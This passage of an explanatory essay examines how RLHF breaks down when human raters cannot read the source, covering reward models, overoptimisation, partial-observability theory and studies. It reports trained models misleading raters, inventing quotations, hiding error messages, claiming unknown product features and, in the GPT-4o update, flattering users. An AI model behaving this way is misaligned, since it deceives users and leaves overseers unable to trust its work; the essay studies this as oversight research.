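# Human evaluation of AI work too large to read, and what it means for reinforcement learning from human feedback

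## How human ratings train a model, and what rating a million-page task would cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it for work whose quality no formula can measure, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. Raters, who are paid to judge the model's outputs, choose the better of two. Training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the ones they chose. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way.

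The method assumes that a rater can tell good work from bad. For a summary of a short news article, the assumption is fairly safe because the rater can read the article first. The assumption fails when the source is very long. Suppose someone asks a model for a 20-page summary of a million-page archive, such as the records of a government ministry. At 300 words a page, that is 300 million words. A rater who opens only the summary can judge whether it reads well, but not its accuracy (whether the source supports each claim) or its coverage (whether it contains what matters most in the source). This million-page task is the running example.

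### From ratings to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes one of the best-documented cases of RLHF. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They started with a model that had already learned to predict text and trained it further in four steps.

The model first learns from demonstrations, which are examples of the task done by people. Stiennon and colleagues used the short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used instruction-following model, hired raters wrote the demonstrations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that this set had about 13,000 prompts. Imitating demonstrations produces a starting model that does the task tolerably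 well.

Next, a rater reads a post and two summaries of it, then picks the better summary. The dataset published by Stiennon and colleagues contains 64,832 of these comparisons.

The developers then train a reward model, a second model that takes a source and an output and returns a single number, r. The number has no meaning by itself. It acquires one through a formula linking the scores of two outputs, A and B, to the chance that a rater prefers A:

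P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. During training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.05 if that probability was 95%, and about 3 if it was 5%. Thousands of small corrections to reduce this penalty bring the scores closer to the raters' choices. The formula that converts scores to probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, developed in 1952 for paired comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, still describe it as standard in RLHF.

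The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. The model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. OpenAI, in a plain-language account of the summarisation project, counts one million of these episodes. No rater reads the summaries that the model writes in them. The score also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

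R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the source, y is the output, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 2.3β points for an output that training has made ten times more likely. Stiennon and colleagues include the term because it keeps the model producing varied outputs instead of collapsing onto one pattern, and because it keeps those outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

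The second reason matters because a reward model only approximates the raters, and a model trained hard enough against it will learn to produce text that it misjudges. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty step by step, raters at first liked the summaries better, then liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to the raters' preferences. The reward model gave high scores to text such as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", the beginning of an overtrained model's summary of a post about taking up gymnastics.

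Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human raters, so that they could look up the "true" score of any output. Under reinforcement learning, the true score rose and then fell, following the curve d(α − β log d). Here α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty strength), and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have drifted. In their experiments, the drift penalty did not improve the true score at a given amount of drift and worked much like stopping training early, though they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. At best, then, the penalty limits how far a model exploits errors in the reward model, but it does not correct the ratings used to train the reward model.

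Human judgement enters RLHF at two points, when people write demonstrations and when they compare outputs. All later steps are computation on the data they supplied. If the raters could not tell which summary was better, the reward model will learn to predict whatever they based their choices on instead.

### Why training needs thousands of varied judgements

A comparison is quick to make, but because it is a choice between two options, it carries at most one bit of information. A written demonstration carries hundreds or thousands. Comparisons are also noisy. Raters in the Reddit project agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The InstructGPT raters, a team of about 40, agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. A reward model therefore has to average over many comparisons to find a pattern.

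The number of comparisons needed is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Their reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from synthetic labels. The larger ones did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to do better than that, but Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that other internal findings contradicted this. The 2,000 figure is best treated as a rough minimum from 2022, and a stronger model might need fewer.

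Past the floor, returns diminish. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the data, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Aouad and colleagues derived a general law that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for the raters. By that law, going from 2,000 comparisons to 64,000 raises the gain by only about a fifth. The permitted drift must also grow with log M, because with few comparisons the model starts to exploit the reward model's errors after only a little optimisation.

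None of this was a great obstacle for short texts, because each label takes only minutes. In his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that InstructGPT needed about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, and that people could have labelled every episode by hand.

The judgements also have to differ from one another. To save reading time, the InstructGPT team asked raters to rank between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons. But comparisons on one prompt are so similar that when the team shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its examples instead of learning a rule) in a single pass. The team stopped this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together, but 36 related comparisons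 still carry less information than 36 unrelated ones.

Ratings also become outdated as training changes the model, because its outputs grow less like the ones the raters saw. Developers therefore collect comparisons on the newer outputs and retrain the reward model. A project that can afford only one round of ratings can't make this correction.

### How a task escapes its raters

A rater can fail to judge an output only because there is too much to read in the time available. The million-page archive need not be hard to understand, and any literate person could check any one claim if given the right page. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, notes more generally that the information needed for a judgement may be available in principle but not feasible to gather in practice.

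Lack of expertise is another barrier. A rater without training in chemistry can read a two-page synthesis plan ten times and still not know whether it would work, and more time would help only if the rater used it to learn chemistry.

Sometimes the evidence needed to rate a piece of work does not exist yet. Whether economic policy advice was good depends on what happens years after a government follows it. The InstructGPT team faced a smaller version of this problem. Early in the project, raters marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how people would use the output. Raters marked visible features instead, such as violent content.

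These barriers often occur together. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of summarising an entire sub-field of science, which a rater could judge only with a great deal of both time and expertise. The barriers are still worth separating because raters need different help with each. A rater who lacks expertise needs explanations they can trust, while one who lacks time needs a way to find the few pages that matter, which explanations can't replace. The discussion from here on is about reading volume, and covers expertise and delayed consequences only where they make that problem worse.

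### Scalable oversight and the fixed human limit

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the general problem its name, "scalable oversight". The problem is how to train a system when its designer has a sound way of evaluating its work but can't use it often. The paper's example is a robot that cleans offices. The designer wants to maximise something like how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on visible dirt would be rewarded for sweeping dirt under the rug.

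"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposed studying this problem through semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a system sees its true reward on a small share of its attempts but its designers judge it on all of them. The system has to learn which easily observed signals predict the true reward, and when they stop doing so. In the million-page task, the true reward is the verdict of someone who has read the archive, and clumsy prose is an easily observed signal, like visible dirt in the paper's cleaning-robot example. The system needs at least a few of these verdicts to calibrate the signals, and for the archive even a few are expensive.

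Later writers use the term more broadly. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, defines scalable oversight as techniques that help people give accurate feedback on complex tasks, and adds that the field has no clear consensus on what the term covers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) focuses on how to supervise systems whose tasks are too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Cost is still a concern in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, which expects human oversight to stay expensive, and too expensive to apply to every action in training even if assisted judgement works. To cover both complexity and cost, scalable oversight can be defined as methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge well or cheaply enough unaided.

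The best-known argument that RLHF will need such methods comes from a talk by Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. As AI advances, models can take on harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike expects RLHF to start failing around the point where the models' tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

Judging is usually easier than making, so the human line sits somewhat above what people can do themselves, though this doesn't make it slope upwards. Leike's examples include sport, where amateur spectators can tell who is winning, and phones, which buyers can compare without being able to build one. His 2022 essay adds that a paper for a leading machine-learning conference takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate review committees agree on 77% of decisions. He acknowledges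 exceptions, mainly in cryptography.

Sources differ on whether models have passed the point where humans can reliably supervise them. In a second talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) said that raters could usually still tell a good chatbot answer from a bad one. His later essay *Alignment is not solved*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, holds that researchers can still read and understand what models produce, but that much of current practice will no longer work the same way once they cannot. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that models have arguably already passed the level at which reliable human supervision keeps them safe, but that alignment has kept improving instead of reaching the feared plateau.

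That is a real disagreement about models in general, and improvement past the crossing would count against the gloomier reading of Leike's argument. There is less to argue about with very long sources, because the human limit is then reading speed, which does not improve with each generation of models. An unaided rater, who has only the source and the output, could not have evaluated million-page work even before language models existed.

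### The bill for one million pages

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At a rounded 240 words a minute, the archive's 300 million words would take 1.25 million minutes, or about 20,800 hours. A full-time working year of 40 hours a week is 2,080 hours, so one person would need ten years to read the archive once, with no holidays, rereading or notes.

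That figure is optimistic. Wu and colleagues, who trained a model to summarise whole novels by splitting them into pieces, found that their raters took over 12 hours on average to read a full book and over one hour more to write a summary. The books in their training set averaged over 100,000 words. At 100,000 words a book, the raters read about 140 words a minute, well below Brysbaert's average, which seems plausible for people who knew they would have to summarise and judge what they read. The archive equals 3,000 such books, which would take 36,000 hours to read at 12 hours each, or about 17 working years. The assumed book length is the least certain part of this estimate. If the books ran to 150,000 words, the total would fall to 24,000 hours.

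The same team also timed raters on the short pieces they are used to. A leaf task is the smallest piece of a divided task and is done directly on the original text. Raters spent about 2.5 minutes reading the passage for a leaf task and 1.5 minutes comparing two summaries of it. They usually made three comparisons per passage, so the reading took about 0.8 minutes per comparison.

As the source grows, judging a summary properly without help takes nearly as long as writing one, because both require reading the source. For a leaf task, a demonstration took 6.5 minutes, including 4 minutes of writing, and a comparison took 4. For a book, the writer spends some 13 hours and the judge a little over 12. For the archive, the judge would spend 20,800 hours on the source and then 50 minutes reading the two 20-page summaries, which total 12,000 words.

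Wu and colleagues also calculated that the time they had for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons would have covered at most 2,000 books if raters had worked on whole books instead of sections. At 13 hours a book, that makes about 26,000 hours. This is an upper limit, since elsewhere the paper reports 10 to 15 minutes for either one demonstration or a set of three comparisons, which puts 100,000 labels somewhere between 6,000 and 25,000 hours, depending on the mix. Even at the upper limit, a single reading of the archive would take about as much time as a large research project had for all its ratings, and only one person would then be able to compare two summaries.

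| Work | Rater hours |
|---|---|
| One comparison on a leaf task, including reading | 0.07 |
| Reading one book | 12 |
| 100,000 labels on pieces of books (ceiling, from Wu and colleagues) | 26,000 |
| Reading the archive once, at 240 words a minute | 20,800 |
| Reading the archive once, at the pace of Wu and colleagues' raters | 36,000 |
| 2,000 comparisons, each on a different archive, at 240 words a minute | 42 million |

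The last row shows that training would take 20,000 working years of reading if every comparison used a new archive and at least 2,000 comparisons were still needed. At an assumed wage of 20 dollars an hour, one reading costs about 417,000 dollars and 2,000 readings cost about 830 million. An organisation with a great deal at stake might pay for one reading to evaluate an important summary, but nobody is likely to pay for 2,000 readings to train a model.

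### Hiring more readers

A thousand readers could split the archive and finish in about 21 hours each, or half a working week. The total cost would be the same, and each reader would have read only 1,000 of the million pages.

Readers can check some claims using only their own share of the documents. If the summary says that a certain official resigned in March 1974, the reader who has the letter can confirm it. Other claims depend on every share. "The ministry never replied to the complaints" is true only if none of the thousand readers has seen a reply. Two documents that contradict each other may also be with different readers, and a thousand readers form 499,500 pairs. It is even harder to judge whether the summary covers the right things. Readers can say what mattered most in their own 1,000 pages, but the summary has only 20 pages, an average of six words for each reader's share. Whether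 a local scandal deserves a paragraph depends on what the other 999 readers found.

So someone still has to judge the whole. Suppose each reader writes half a page of notes. The notes fill 500 pages, which one person can read in about ten hours and then compare with the summary. But that person is judging the summary against a thousand other people's decisions about what to leave out. Wu and colleagues describe how dividing up a novel this way can lose a main theme made up of small, scattered hints of love or resentment, each too slight to enter a chapter summary. The equivalent in an archive could be a slow change in how officials worded their refusals, which no single reader would note.

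A single reader who works through all one million pages avoids this difficulty, but needs ten years to do it. By then he or she will have forgotten much of what he or she read in the first year, and the model that wrote the summary will be long out of date. One verdict also wouldn't settle much, because careful raters often disagree even about Reddit posts.

### Using one archive many times

The obvious way to save time is to have raters read the archive once and then compare many pairs of summaries. Raters who somehow knew the archive well could compare a new pair in about an hour. Two thousand comparisons would then add 2,000 hours to the 20,800 already spent reading, and the total would fit within the book project's budget.

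However, all 2,000 comparisons would concern one archive. A reward model could learn from them that summaries of this archive should mention the 1974 resignation and should not inflate the quarrel over office space. That knowledge would not help it judge summaries of the next archive, which involves other people and events. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the gain from M comparisons cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where σ is the spread in quality between responses and p is the chance that any given response is a candidate answer to a new prompt. A summary of one archive is almost never a candidate summary of another, so p is close to zero. The product pM therefore stays small even for a large M, and so does the possible gain.

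The model is simplified and treats the quality of each response as independent of the others. Real reward models also learn general preferences, such as one for clear structure, and some of those would carry over to other archives. But raters can teach a preference for clear structure using short documents, at a few minutes per comparison. A million-page archive could also teach how to choose 20 pages out of a million, though a reward model trained on only one archive cannot separate the principle of selection from the particular facts selected.

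A compromise between one archive and 2,000 would still require a great deal of reading. If raters ranked nine summaries per archive, the most that the InstructGPT raters handled for one prompt, each archive would yield 36 comparisons. Collecting 2,000 comparisons would then take 56 archives and 1.2 million hours of reading, or about 560 working years. The comparisons would also provide less information than their number suggests, since a full ranking of nine items carries about 18 bits, half of what 36 independent choices could carry.

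## What a model learns when raters judge work they have not read

A developer who cannot pay for ten years of reading can still ask raters to choose between two 20-page summaries of the archive. The dataset records their choice the same way whether or not they opened the archive. Raters who did not open it probably chose the summary with a clearer structure, a more confident tone, more precise dates and fewer loose ends, and training will make the summarising model write more summaries like that.

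Those features do not always go with accuracy and coverage. A model can write a precise date that is wrong, and inventing a plausible detail is often easier than finding the real one in a million pages. Training on such ratings therefore favours summaries that look right, even when they are inaccurate or incomplete.

### Ten false claims among two hundred

Suppose one summary makes 200 claims, of which 10 are false. It reads smoothly and never hesitates. The other summary has no false claims, but it says in several places that the records conflict or that a file is missing. The rater picks ten claims from the first summary at random and looks up the page cited for each. The chance that all ten are true is

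(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (181/191) ≈ 0.59

In 59% of comparisons, the rater finds nothing wrong. If these raters always choose the more polished summary, it wins 59% of the time despite being partly invented. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a lead of 0.37 points. The polished summary would still win just over half its comparisons with 13 false claims, but less than half with 14.

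The result depends on how strongly raters prefer polish. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a conceptual paper on truthfulness in language models, argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. If one in six raters who found no errors still chose the careful summary, each summary would win about half the comparisons. With 5 false claims instead of 10, the check would find no errors 77% of the time, and the polished summary would win most comparisons if more than about two-thirds of the raters who found no errors preferred it.

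The rater's check also helps training less than it helps the single comparison. A reward model trained only on the summaries and the rater's choices gets no information about which claims the rater looked up or why a polished summary lost, so it can't distinguish a loss caused by an invented claim from noise in the ratings. It will learn that polished summaries usually win, and it will give the same high score to a polished summary that is entirely true and to one that is partly invented.

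A rater who checks a sample of claims from a summary can't find omissions that way, because a claim missing from the summary can't be in the sample. The section on checking finished summaries covers how many claims a rater should check and how to look for omissions.

### A theory of raters who see only part

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF optimises when raters see only part of what happened. Call everything that happened s and the part the rater sees o. For the million-page task, s is the archive together with the summary, and o is the summary alone. G(s) is the true worth of s by the rater's own values. Since the rater does not know s, he or she forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each thing that might lie behind the visible part, and judges by the average:

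G_obs = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns G_obs, up to a constant, and trains the model to maximise it. The rater overestimates the work when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. Lang and colleagues define two failures in these terms, both measured against a model that is truly the best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: raters overestimate the model's work by more on average, and the model scores higher as a result.
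- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate the model's work by less on average, but its true worth is lower.

The paper's main example of inflation is an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, and a trusting rater who sees no errors assumes the installation worked. RLHF then teaches the assistant to hide errors. A summarising model can do much the same thing. Suppose the archive contains two incompatible reasons for an official's resignation. If the model reports the conflict, its summary looks unfinished. If it states one reason as fact, the summary scores higher and the rater overestimates its quality. The paper's definition of inflation does not require any intent on the model's part.

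Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it to make a good impression, leaving no time to plan the next steps. A 20-page summary would have the same problem if eight pages of quotations and page references that reassure the rater took the place of events it should have covered.

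Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of the failures must occur whenever the ratings favour models that are not the best over one that is. Making raters more suspicious doesn't remove the problem. In a second software example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and a rater who distrusts missing output teaches the assistant to print long logs that the rater would rather not read.

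The proof assumes that raters have fixed values and choose more reliably when outputs differ more in G_obs. It also assumes that they have beliefs about what an output doesn't show them, but don't know how the model that produced it tends to behave. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the model behaves could correct for what was hidden, and G_obs would then be the right training target, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. They consider their assumptions about raters generous overall, since real people are less consistent.

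Another assumption, which matters more for the archive, is that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. This holds for a rater who reads only the summary, but not for one who checks ten random claims, so the proof does not strictly cover the example above. The proof also describes the end point of unlimited training. Real training stops earlier, so the theory shows which way training pushes a model, but not how far a given model will move.

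### Experiments with hurried raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect on real people. One of their two tasks used QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test on passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answers, so researchers know which answers are right when they use the test to imitate a rater who has not read the source. Debate experiments have used QuALITY for the same purpose.

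Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose one and argued for it. Raters could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. At 240 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of the passage. In the other task, a model wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could write and run their own tests.

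The team trained models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task they used two reward models, one at a time. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The 35 raters for the reading task were experienced readers, and the 10 for programming were students who knew the language.

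| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

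True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They did not put in less effort after RLHF. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained models invented more convincing quotations, selected misleading passages, and argued consistently for wrong answers where the starting model had contradicted itself. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

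The set-up behind these striking results was worse than the paper suggests. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. The model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. When the critics used GPT-4o to check these shortened passages, it rated 86% to 88% of them as insufficient to settle the question. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only learn to sound convincing. In the critics' reruns, it learned to give the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

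Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the reward based on general chat preferences, but they gave both models the full passage, used a newer model that could fit it, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and prompt but removed the passages, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain on the other two rewards. In the programming task, roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, which was a milder form of the same fault. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had deliberately limited the information to imitate real raters, who cannot check long texts.

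The criticism is right about ordinary RLHF. A developer whose model summarises news articles will give the reward model the article, so Wen and colleagues' figures probably overstate what happens in that case. With an archive of a million pages, however, the reward model will normally score work without the source in its input. The archive would be some 400 million tokens long, about 3,000 times what the critics' replacement model could take in at once.

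The other fault is less applicable to the million-page task, because a model that summarises an archive may have read all of it. The experiment closest to that task would give the model the whole source and the reward model none of it. Chandna and colleagues did not test that combination, because they removed the passage from both at once.

An experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case of raters judging work they have not read. An AI shop assistant had a table of product features, while the customer could see only the price. The experiment compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. When the table showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the share of replies claiming it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the table left the feature blank, that share rose from 20.9% to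 84.5%, and the share of replies saying the feature was unknown fell from 62% to 10%.

Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that it still tracked the facts but had mainly stopped reporting them. This is deceptive inflation of the kind that Lang and colleagues describe, and it was greatest where honesty required admitting ignorance. The models were small (7 and 8 billion parameters) and the training rewarded only satisfaction, so the percentages are weak evidence about a large 2026 model trained on many signals. But the results show that giving a model the facts doesn't ensure that it reports them when the reward comes from someone who lacks them.

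### Over-optimising the reward model

A reward model can also go wrong when raters judge perfectly well. Gao and colleagues use a simple case to explain part of the decline in true quality that they measured in 2022. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus random noise, with both following a normal distribution. For each point that training adds to the score, true quality then rises on average by only

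Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much something differs from one output to the next. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of each gain is real. If it has nine times the variance, 10% is real. For raters who have not read the archive, polish works much like noise, and the share of real improvement could be very small. Quality never falls in this simple case, though. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so the noise must have had a different shape or the model must have found outputs that the reward model badly misjudged.

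Later work has found the same pattern in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length, which such models often use as a shortcut, did not solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that over-optimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete. It also occurs when developers leave the model unchanged and pick its highest-scoring outputs.

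More comparisons help against random errors. Aouad and colleagues, whose 2026 law links the attainable gain to the number of comparisons, repeated their experiments with noise that changed about a third (33.6%) of the stand-in rater's labels. The gain still grew with the amount of data along nearly the same curve, because random errors tend to cancel out.

Most raters who have not read the archive lean towards the more confident summary, so their mistakes do not cancel out. Collecting more of these comparisons helps the reward model predict that leaning more exactly, but it does not make the ratings more faithful to the archive. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues could have seen this problem in their experiments, because both treated the stand-in rater's verdict as the truth and measured how far the reward model differed from it.

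### The sycophancy update of April 2025

Ratings have made a deployed model behave worse at least once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI counted about 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

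The GPT-4o update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong call. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement from the company that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

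The episode is not a clean test of the theory, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that separates their effects. The ratings also came from ordinary users, who have different motives from paid raters. Chandna and colleagues insist on that difference, although they accept that training on user feedback has made real products misleading.

The users could read every word they rated, but they could not see how the advice would affect their lives weeks later. They were missing information about consequences, not about source material. OpenAI also caught the problem within days, because anyone who chatted with the model could recognise flattery. If training had taught a model to invent details about page 612,000 of an archive, user reports would hardly have revealed it, and the results of the user tests would have looked just as good.

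### Human values that raters of fragments cannot express

False claims are easier to catch, because a rater with the right page can recognise one. But much of what people want from a summary of a public archive has to be judged against the whole archive, including whether the summary gives fair weight to conflicting accounts, what it leaves out, and whom the omissions harm.

Suppose the archive holds 34,000 complaints from people whom the ministry had moved from their homes, and the ministry answered 4,000 of them. If a summary says only that the ministry answered 4,000 complaints, a rater who checks the claim will find it true. Liang and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with literal truths. Their example is a fund that advertises its strong past returns without mentioning the high risks. A rater could approve all 200 claims in a summary that is misleading in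 this way throughout.

Judging fair weight poses a similar problem. Raters who see only the summary may prefer one that gives the ministry and the residents equal space, because equal space looks fair. If the evidence overwhelmingly supports the residents, equal space misrepresents it, and training will reward that misrepresentation. Raters who see only a fragment, such as one page and the sentence based on it, cannot judge balance at all.

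People harmed by an omission are unlikely to be among the raters. If a family misses out on compensation because a summary left out the relevant decision, that family will never give the summary a bad rating.

A result from Lang and colleagues makes the loss precise. Two raters might both think there is a 90% chance that a summary is complete and a 10% chance that it leaves out the residents' complaints. The first values a complete summary at 10 points and one with the omission at 0, for an average of 9. The second doesn't care about the complaints and values both at 9, which also averages 9. If every summary leaves them with the same suspicion, the two raters will make the same choices in every comparison. A reward model trained on those choices can't learn that the first rater cares about the complaints, however large its dataset.

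Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean the range of values that fit the same ratings. They show that it can disappear when different outputs make raters suspect different things and the developer knows what the raters believe. A method that accounted for the rater's limited view found the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, while standard RLHF found it in none. For an archive, the method would need a model of what a person believes about the unread part, and nobody has one. They also suggest mixing many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from people who have seen everything.

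Raters can state their values in advance, for example by asking that a summary fairly represent the views of affected residents. This gives the model a goal, but someone who has not seen the archive cannot tell whether a particular summary met it.

### The reply that RLHF has worked

Companies have trained their chatbots with imperfect ratings for years without turning them into convincing liars. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". One might expect them to be less aligned if training rewarded only apparent quality.

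The same essay attributes the success to people being able to read a transcript and see what is wrong with it, which lets developers find and fix faults. The author thinks current models are still safely within the range where this is possible. Jan Leike says something similar in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*: the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. On this view, RLHF has succeeded mainly where raters could see what they were judging, so its success is poor evidence about archives that nobody reads.

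The essay treats sheer volume as a minor problem. It acknowledges that some transcripts are long enough for people to need a model's help, but sees no fundamental difficulty, because the model being judged is only doing a lot of things that people could understand. That may well be true for a long transcript. But with a million pages, the rater depends on the helping model for nearly everything, including which pages to look at, so the developer has to know whether that model can be trusted.

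Some optimists make a different argument, which doesn't depend on raters seeing everything. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues that a model is benign after its first training on text, and that reinforcement learning selects too weakly to push it far from there. This has some force, because Lang and colleagues' theory describes the end point of training but doesn't cover how quickly a model gets there. Chandna and colleagues' experiment also offers some support. Once the reward model could read the passage, general chat preferences were enough to raise accuracy by 23 points, although nobody had rated answers about those passages.

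The shop assistant is a counterexample, at least for small models and a reward with a single objective. Before RLHF, it admitted ignorance in most cases where it lacked the information, and RLHF removed most of that honesty. With a strong drift penalty or an early stop, a model would keep more of its earlier habits, but it would also learn less from the uninformed ratings, and nothing new about accuracy or coverage. Any honesty such a model shows when working on an archive must come from training on other work, which raters could check.

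## Rating small tasks and relying on the model to carry the lesson over to large ones

The easiest way to avoid uninformed ratings of long work is to have people rate only short work. Raters compare summaries of documents short enough to read, and the developer trains a model on those comparisons, expecting it to behave just as well on an archive. Each comparison takes minutes, however long the sources the model will later work on. Several developers have described training long-context models, which take in hundreds of pages or more at once, roughly this way.

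### How developers train long-context models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, describes models that can take in 128,000 tokens, or about 320 pages. The team called it "largely impractical" to have people annotate examples that long, because reading them is slow and tedious. But when the team fine-tuned the models (trained them on example answers) using only short texts, the models' performance on long texts fell significantly.

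Earlier versions of Llama 3 therefore wrote the long examples. For summaries, a model summarised a document in chunks of 8,000 tokens, about 20 pages each, and then summarised the summaries. The new model learned to produce the final summary from the full document. The best training mix contained only 0.1% of these synthetic long examples. For preference training, the team used only short texts and saw no harm to long-context performance, as long as fine-tuning had already made the model good at long tasks. The team suspected this was because preference training takes fewer steps than fine-tuning.

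If that guess is right, the result is less encouraging than it sounds. Training that barely changes how a model handles long documents won't make the model worse at them, but it won't teach the model to apply the raters' preferences to them either.

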